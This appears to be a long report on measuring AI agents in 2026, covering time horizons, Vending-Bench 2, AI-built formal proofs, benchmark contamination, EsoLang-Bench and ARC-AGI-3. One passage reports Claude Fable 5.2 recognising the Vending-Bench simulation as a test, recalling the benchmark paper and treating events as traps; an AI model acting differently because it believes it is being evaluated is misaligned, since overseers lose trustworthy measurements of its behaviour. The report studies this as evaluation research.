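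The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to criticise the forecasts built on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure for comparable models and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply an in-house 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

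Part of this gap comes from choosing 80 per cent as the success threshold. Success of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two hours or a little more, which would be at least ten times the 80 per cent horizon. In the original METR study, the ratio was between four and six. Success on OpenAI's own tasks therefore seems to fall only slowly with length, and agents often fail at short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Naam also discusses the objection that some in-house tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent were, an agent would have to solve 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

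Even so, impossible tasks and the choice of threshold are unlikely to fully explain a gap this large. A 50 per cent horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is still well over ten times what the in-house results suggest. Naam is right that METR's horizons don't measure the length of job an agent can take over in an office, and METR says so too. The data are less useful for explaining why agents do worse on the in-house tasks. Those tasks depend on knowledge of OpenAI's code and habits that no outsider has, so a skilled freelancer would do worse on them too.

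METR's November update moves further from automatic scoring by including tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. If both statements are correct, the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since each result needs an expert's opinion.

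### A simulated year in business

A simulation can include some of the messiness of real work and cover a far longer period than it would be practical to time a person. The best-known example is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The model pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Its score is the money in its bank account after one simulated year.

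Andon Labs added several complications after running real vending machines. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
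| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

These averages, from five or six runs each, come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of the collapses that had ruined some runs of the original benchmark. They also found good prices, either by haggling persistently or by changing supplier. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than the older Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the margin of $2,094 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it may be due to chance.

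The steady tool use is good evidence that current models can stay coherent over thousands of dependent steps, but weaker evidence that they generalise. The year is simulated time, not a year of human work, and once a model running the vending machine has found suppliers and set its prices, most of what follows is a variation on what it has already done. The balance also doesn't measure a model's time horizon, so a model that earns twice as much can't necessarily manage tasks twice as long.

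Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general benchmarks, ranked only twelfth when Andon Labs tested it in November. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

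Contamination normally raises a score, but this model did badly despite having information about how the test worked. Treating its suppliers as possibly invented may have made it too cautious, although Andon Labs' account doesn't rule out that it was just a poor negotiator. Either way, its result may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business, where it would have no paper about the test to draw on and less reason to treat its suppliers as invented.

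### Two very large proofs

The most impressive long projects of 2026 were in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, followed with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The published proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

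These projects would take people far more labour than any task in METR's suite, but they are poor evidence that an agent could manage a long, open-ended project, mainly because each step can be checked exactly. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a mistake can't go unnoticed and spoil later work. An agent can also try again as often as it likes. If each attempt at a small result has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed, and the checker will identify it. A business has no program that can pick out the one good strategy among 50.

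The work is also easy to divide, because a large proof consists of many smaller results, each with a precise statement. Once a result has been stated, one agent can prove it while others use it without knowing the proof. METR does not count work of this kind as a long task when the pieces are independent, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

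The pieces of a large proof are not fully independent, so METR's exclusion only partly applies. Someone has to choose definitions that work across the whole project, and a badly stated result can waste the effort of every agent that relies on it. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated result, but it doesn't check whether that is the result people wanted. Repairing errors in the published classification also required some original mathematics. But the agents began with a detailed human proof and had people directing them, so they didn't have to decide what to attempt or whether the overall plan would work.

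The 11 and 24 days are calendar time for a team. If 36 agents had worked without a break for 24 days, they would have done 864 agent-days of work, more than two years' worth, though no single agent would have needed to follow one line of thought for more than a few hours. Cotra saw something similar in software, where agents had written a web browser and a compiler when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. These projects would take a person weeks or months, but both had very precise specifications. Agents may be able to take on projects far beyond their measured horizon if a company can specify the work that precisely and check each piece. Otherwise, even half a day's work may need close supervision.

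## Can secret, new or altered questions tell transfer from memory?

A time horizon combines results from tasks that training covered and tasks that it didn't, and testers usually can't tell which are which. One remedy is to control what the system could have seen before by keeping questions secret, writing new ones, or altering old ones so that a remembered answer is wrong. Each method blocks a particular kind of memory, but training on similar questions can still raise scores under most of them.

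### Five designs

Suppose a public test asks: "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" A model that has seen the question can give the correct answer, 29, without doing any arithmetic.

| Design | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret question | A similar question that the tester never publishes | Copying the answer from the web | Practice on similar questions, or a leak |
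| Question written after training ended | A similar question published next month | Any copy of that question in the training data | Practice on older questions of the same pattern |
| Reworded question | Ben has 3 crates of 12 bottles and gives away 7 | Recall that depends on the exact words | Recall of the answer |
| Changed numbers | 4 boxes of 15, and Anna gives away 8 | Recall of the answer | A memorised routine for this type of question |
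| Changed rules | The original question, with every number in base nine | Using the memorised routine unchanged | The new version may simply be harder |

In base nine, "12" means eleven, so Anna starts with 33 pencils and keeps 26, counting in base ten. The correct answer in base nine is 28, and a model that answers 29 has ignored the rule.

A secret test can influence which model a developer releases, even if the developer never sees the questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that information about a test can leak through the evaluator if someone queries the same held-out set repeatedly. If a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer half of all such questions correctly, chance alone will typically move each version's score on a secret test of 100 questions by about five points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent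 on average, and the developer may release it as an improvement. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect.

Questions written after existing models were trained have a different weakness in that later models may train on them. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, deals with this by continually adding problems.

### Early results on altered questions

GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that developers have used since 2021 to test multi-step reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set written to match it in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Memory of particular questions had therefore inflated some scores, but even the worst-affected models kept most of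 their accuracy.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and a single model's score could differ by more than ten points between sets that varied only in these details. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. That larger drop is poor evidence of memorisation, because an irrelevant detail can mislead someone who has never seen the question.

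In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks with altered rules. The model almost always added two-digit numbers correctly in base ten, but was much less accurate in base nine. They also asked simple questions to check that it understood the new rule, so they could tell whether it had misunderstood the instructions or failed to apply them.

These drops were measured in models from 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for current ones. School arithmetic is also now too easy to separate the leading systems. The 2026 experiments test how far practice on near-copies can raise a score, and whether agents can program in languages they have rarely seen.

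### Copies that filters miss

Developers try to prevent contamination by removing test questions from the training data. The filters that most developers describe rely mainly on matching text, so a paraphrase can pass through them. A thorough check also compares meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, first looking for identical passages, then retrieving near-duplicates and assessing whether the tasks were the same in substance.

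Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many semantic duplicates of test items remain in training data. A semantic duplicate is a training item that teaches a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of the pre-training text for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. For example, one test item asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained a function that did the same job with different code and names.

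They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of their problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. No single published filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. The MBPP result is evidence of broad coverage in the training data more than of carelessness, since nobody could teach a model Python without covering exercises like flattening a list.

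Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They tested it on both halves and on TrueDetective, a related test built from detective puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Practised half of MuSR | Other half of MuSR | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
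| Rewritten versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |

The model improved by about 20 points both on MuSR questions it had practised and on ones it had not, so it had learned how to do MuSR questions in general. Testing it on a secret half of the benchmark would have suggested a large gain in reasoning, but its score on the related test did not change.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. The evidence that it is shallow is limited, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective and might have had to improve much more before its score changed. On MBPP, practice with rewritten exercises raised the score on the unpractised half from 46.4 to 53.6 per cent. Some of the benefit also carried over to HumanEval, another programming test, where the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

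In a more realistic experiment, 500 of 10,000 training examples were rewritten MuSR questions, four for each practised question. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the unpractised half than versions trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The researchers took the rate of four in 10,000 from MBPP, and their search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how such exposure would affect a score, but it does not show that any published MuSR score is too high.

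They recommend also reporting a second test from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance before training. If training raises the score only on the main test, the model has probably learned that test's type of question and little else.

### Practising for the type of test

A developer can raise a model's test score without training it on exact or reworded copies of the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that draws on knowledge of a test when preparing a model. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pre-training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to runners training at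 altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave them an advantage that the organisers never tried to ban.

Researchers compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and others later. For the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This cut the newer models' lead to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance.

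To check this correction, they gave the practice to only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead much like the one the newer models had, and that lead disappeared when the other older models received the same practice.

The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, one of school science and one of common sense. In the original format, a model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and the newer models did no better than the older ones. When the researchers listed the options in the question, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The newer models were better at taking multiple-choice tests, and leaked answers are unlikely to explain their lead because the questions were the same in both formats.

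Equal practice makes a comparison between two base models fairer, but it doesn't measure transfer. A model that could have handled the questions without practice gets no credit for that, because the other models are trained for them too. Measuring transfer requires tasks that nobody prepared the model for. Equal practice also requires access to train every model in the comparison, which outsiders often lack for the leading commercial systems. Still, the experiment gives strong reason for caution about progress on familiar benchmarks. By one measure, equal practice cut the newer models' improvement over the best earlier results for a given amount of computation to about a sixth of its original size.

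### When a secret test resembles the public one

The ARC Prize Foundation's private puzzles made remembered solutions useless for several years, but they were of the same general type as the public puzzles. Practising on huge numbers of generated puzzles can therefore prepare a model for both sets. The foundation warns of such practice in *ARC-AGI-3* and believes that leading models have had it, whether or not their developers intended it.

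Competitors have used the method openly. A team from NVIDIA won the foundation's 2025 competition with a score of 24 per cent. The team trained a small model of four billion parameters on computer-generated data, then trained it further during the test.

For commercial models, the evidence is that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code, which the foundation's prompt did not include. It referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", and both are correct. Picking two different colours at random from the ten would match both digits about once in 90 attempts, even if the model already treated the digits as colours.

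The match doesn't imply that Gemini 3 had seen the private puzzles, since the public ones use the same code. A tester could measure how much the exposure helped by swapping the digits consistently throughout each puzzle, which would leave its logic intact. If the score fell, the model had been relying on the familiar format.

The foundation concludes that secret items can test generalisation only if they differ in kind from any public examples. Generated practice is then much less useful, because a developer has no examples from which to generate the right kind of task. A low score is also harder to interpret, because entrants meet new content and a new type of problem at the same time. The protection may not last, because developers can begin to prepare for the new type once testers describe it in public. They can do this for the foundation's latest test, which uses games with unstated rules.

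### The same problems in obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) keep the problem the same but change the programming language in which a model must solve it, rather than hiding the questions. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people design as curiosities and rarely use for real work.

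Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program is laid out as a play. Each language can in principle express any computation that Python can.

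These languages are rare in public code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Developers also have little commercial reason to train models on them.

Each model received the language's documentation and a description of the problem, and its program had to pass all six tests. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 98.8 per cent. The table shows the percentage solved in the obscure languages, using each model's best result from five prompting methods.

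| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

All the solved problems came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The best method was to run the program, show the model what had gone wrong and let it revise its code up to five times. Using a second model as a critic gave no further improvement.

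The models made different errors in different languages. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 usually produced a valid program that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, it rarely produced a valid program at all, because it kept adding visible characters even when the prompt forbade them.

The project page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* (March 2026) concluded from such scores that models succeed at ordinary programming through memorisation of training data instead of "genuine programming reasoning". But the page also reported that coding agents that could run their own programs were about twice as accurate as models that were only prompted, which hints that the conclusion was premature. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, solved 13.8 per cent of the Brainfuck problems.

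### What happened when agents got better tools

By June the results were different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could now edit files, run programs as often as they liked and reuse their work from earlier problems. They had three submissions per problem, and after each one they learned only how many of the hidden tests their program had passed. The table compares the results with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects.

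| Agent's model | Obscure languages, average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

No model could write Whitespace without tools. When GPT-5.4 could run its code, it went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them, and Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages. The earlier score of zero was therefore little evidence of whether the model could work out a solution in Whitespace if it could run its code.

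On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in their instructions suggested it. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and have the computer track its position.

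GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck show how much each kind of help may have contributed:

| Conditions | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 |
| Full tools, but writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Full tools, with Python programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The first two rows come from Sharma and Chopra's experiment and the others from the later one, which differed in several ways, so comparisons between the two experiments are only approximate. The last two rows are a controlled comparison and suggest that generating the code accounted for most of the final score, though the agent also did far better than before when it had to write Brainfuck directly. For GPT-5.4, JavaScript or Rust worked almost as well as Python.

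This is transfer in the ordinary sense, because the agents used skill in a familiar language to solve problems in an unfamiliar one. They had to understand what each Brainfuck command does to write generators that worked, but this does not show that they became fluent in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues also cannot rule out earlier practice, because they could not inspect the training data, and they do not claim that the languages were wholly new to the models. Programmers have been writing tools that generate Brainfuck for years, and the agents may have seen some of them.

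The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified lie within 7 points of one another, but their scores in the obscure languages differ by up to 88 points. Kimi K2.5 looked comparable to the leaders on familiar work but solved almost nothing in the obscure languages other than Whitespace. It ran in a different harness from the others, which might explain part of the gap. However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about as well as before when the researchers moved them to that harness.

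Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the weaker agents. A written description of the leading agents' strategy barely helped. A small library of working Python code for building generators, with no solutions in it, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the right components once they had them, but had been unable to build them. For a company with a private programming language, supplying such a library may matter more than choosing a model with a slightly better benchmark score.

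### Harder, or only less familiar?

An altered question may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The Python scores in EsoLang-Bench show that the underlying problems were easy for these models, but they don't measure the added difficulty of writing in Brainfuck, where even multiplication takes nested loops.

Sharma and Chopra argue that a language's rarity matters more than its difficulty. They cite AI's success at olympiad mathematics and open research problems, and its high accuracy in less common languages such as Rust. But success at hard mathematics does not show how hard it is to write Brainfuck without running it. Their own counts of GitHub projects also fit the argument poorly. There were 125 for Whitespace and only 86 for Befunge-98, yet models without tools did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. One of the researchers wrote correct solutions to most of the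 problems using the same documentation, which shows that those problems are solvable, but the paper reports no success rate for human programmers.

GSM1k matched its new questions to the old ones in difficulty before testing any model. Wu and colleagues checked whether models understood the instructions, which removes misreading as another source of difficulty. Neither method can fully separate the effect of a rule being unfamiliar from the effect of it being awkward.

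Sharma and Chopra name a stronger control, which is to invent a small language of matched complexity and vary how much of it a model sees in training. A tester could do this with two invented languages, A and B, and two copies of one model, each trained on a different language. Suppose the copies then solve these percentages of the same problems:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 90 | 50 |
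| Copy trained on B | 70 | 70 |

The first copy scores 40 points lower on B than on A, and half of that fall comes from unfamiliarity. Averaged over both copies, the score is 80 per cent in the language a copy practised and 60 per cent in the one it didn't, a difference of 20 points. The other 20 points come from the difficulty of B, since the two copies average 80 per cent on A and 60 per cent on B. Someone who tested only the first copy couldn't separate the two effects and might attribute the whole fall to unfamiliarity.

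The design requires control over training. Gangloff and Hůla had that control with their small puzzle model, but outside testers don't have it with a commercial one. Those testers can instead give both versions of a test to people and see how far their scores fall. People are an imperfect comparison, though, because most of them have also practised base ten all their lives.

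## How well do AI systems learn games whose rules they are not told?

People are a fairer comparison when a task is new to them as well as to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 games with this in mind and paid members of the public to play every game.

### Games made for a single test

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 135 turn-based games from the foundation's own studio. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, and a model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan its moves.

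The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition in which entries run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, meaning rules for how things on the screen behave. A developer who studies all 25 public games still doesn't know what the others require, so the benchmark tests developer-aware generalisation. This version has more than four private games for every public one, whereas the previous version had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

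The designers also limited the prior knowledge that a player could use. The games rely only on "core knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose other shapes, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, digits, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

To check that two games were distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each separate solution took 1,000 lines, the designers would reject the pair only if a program of 1,000 lines or fewer solved both games. Two games whose solutions shared 800 lines would need about 1,200 lines together, so they would pass. The check removes near-copies but allows games with a great deal in common. It also compares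 the games only with one another, not with a model's training data.

Ten members of the public tried each game, usually for up to 20 minutes. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

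### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level that it completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

The human figure is the median among the people who completed that level. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Later levels carry more weight because they combine lessons from earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5.

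| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

This agent scores 4.75 out of 15, or about 32 per cent, although it completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

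The formula caps the ratio before squaring it, so the highest possible level score is about 132 per cent, although the paper's text gives 115 per cent. An agent can therefore use quick levels to make up for slow ones, but not for levels it never finished, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. That limit would be 67 per cent here. Testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for completing one is 4 per cent.

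Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret, because an agent that understands all the games but is slow can score about the same as one that understands hardly any of them. An agent that finished every level in four times the human number of actions would score 6.25 per cent, while one that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and got no further would score 6.7 per cent.

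The number of moves measures experience, as the term is used in Chollet's formula for intelligence. The score does not penalise priors, so the benchmark relies on games designed to make earlier knowledge useless.

According to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. The definition of the human baseline appears unchanged, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also defines it as the median among players who completed the level.

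### From half a per cent to 81 per cent

The foundation compares commercial models using what it calls the standard harness, software that gives the model no tools and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The table shows scores with this harness.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
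| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

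Before these models arrived, a small program from the company Tufa Labs had already scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games in a trial competition in August 2025. It trained an image-recognition network to predict which moves would change the screen, then concentrated on those moves. The foundation regards this as well-directed search rather than understanding. But the leading language models of March 2026 did far worse on the full benchmark, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that their successors GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 per cent.

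The rise between July and September may have been less sudden than it looks in the table. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a baseline of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 without NVIDIA's own agent software. If that figure refers to comparable games, at least one model scored between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The scoring also exaggerates some kinds of progress, since an agent that halves the number of moves it needs can quadruple its score without solving any more games.

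ARC Prize's observations suggest, though, that most of the increase came from models understanding more games rather than playing more efficiently. The foundation found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, because the systems would need to explore much more.

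Astra's score also depended heavily on how much it reasoned, falling from 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5 per cent at the lowest. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at the lowest setting. This may be because the model then did its thinking in its visible notes. The standard harness keeps those notes but discards hidden reasoning. When a different harness preserved the hidden reasoning, Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent.

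Playing the 55 semi-private games at the highest setting cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC-AGI-3 rewards using fewer moves, which matters when every trial is slow or dangerous, but its scores give a buyer little idea of whether learning the task this way is affordable.

### How Astra wrote down the rules

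Astra's notes are the best available evidence of how it learned a game. In them it recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, using a compact notation it made up for each game. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's denser and more precise.

In one game, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra recorded which grid cell operated each control, then wrote its plan as a sequence of changes: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. In another game, Astra tracked the turn, its own position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything.

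Such notes reduce a picture of 4,096 cells to a few quantities and rules. The model can then work out the result of several moves without making them, which saves actions. The coding agents that Sharma and colleagues tested similarly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck. In both cases the systems translated an unfamiliar problem into a form they could handle well. Astra has clearly had a lot of practice with code and algebra, so its success at the games may be transfer from those subjects.

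The notes don't prove that Astra won this way, because a model can describe a game clearly and still choose its moves in some other way. A tester could check by deleting one rule from the notes, or replacing it with a false one, and seeing whether the model's next moves changed to match.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setting where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added a second to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Without this check, a wrong understanding of the game would lead to a long series of unnoticed mistakes. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

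### Open systems on sealed games

Testing a commercial model on the semi-private games means sending them to the company that runs it. The foundation accepts that this brings a small risk of leaks. By September, OpenAI's servers had processed the games for earlier models, though there is no evidence that the company trained on them. The annual competition avoids the risk because entrants submit a complete system, which runs without internet access on games its builders have never seen.

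Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which won the 2025 trial, also won the full competition in December 2026, with 72.56 per cent. Fields Model came second, and won the final contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered a grand prize of $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100 per cent on the games, and nobody claimed it.

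*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems. Frieder built it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. The model was too large for the competition's hardware, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored some of the remaining weights at three bits each. The reduced model then ran on a single graphics card within the nine-hour limit.

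Frieder's agent guesses how a game works and makes a few moves to test the guess. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts it may need again. These files remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover a rule on level 5 that it learned on level 1. Recording rejected guesses also saves it from using moves to test them again. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the leaderboard shown during the competition, but that score isn't directly comparable with the winner's final score.

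Fox and colleagues, who won first prize for the best paper, instead give the model a complete record of everything it has seen and done as its memory. The model searches this record by writing code. A summary is shorter, but it can leave out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time and is later needed to solve a level. A complete record avoids this, provided the model knows what to look for.

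Neither method trains the model on the game it is playing. In Frieder's system, the model learns during a game only through the text it reads and the files it writes. The result shows that a model with fixed weights can discover a game's rules by experiment and then rely on them for several levels. It doesn't refute Byrnes's prediction that a model could not build new knowledge of a field while its weights stayed fixed, because the rules of a small game are far simpler than a new science.

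The competition's weakness is that the entrants knew what type of test they were preparing for. Frieder entered one version that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, and the instructions to test guesses in short batches came from a person who had thought about these games in particular. *ARC-AGI-3* calls such preparation domain-specific overfitting, and the foundation keeps systems designed for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another such system and acknowledges that its tools might have adapted indirectly to the public games, which only a test on private games could rule out.

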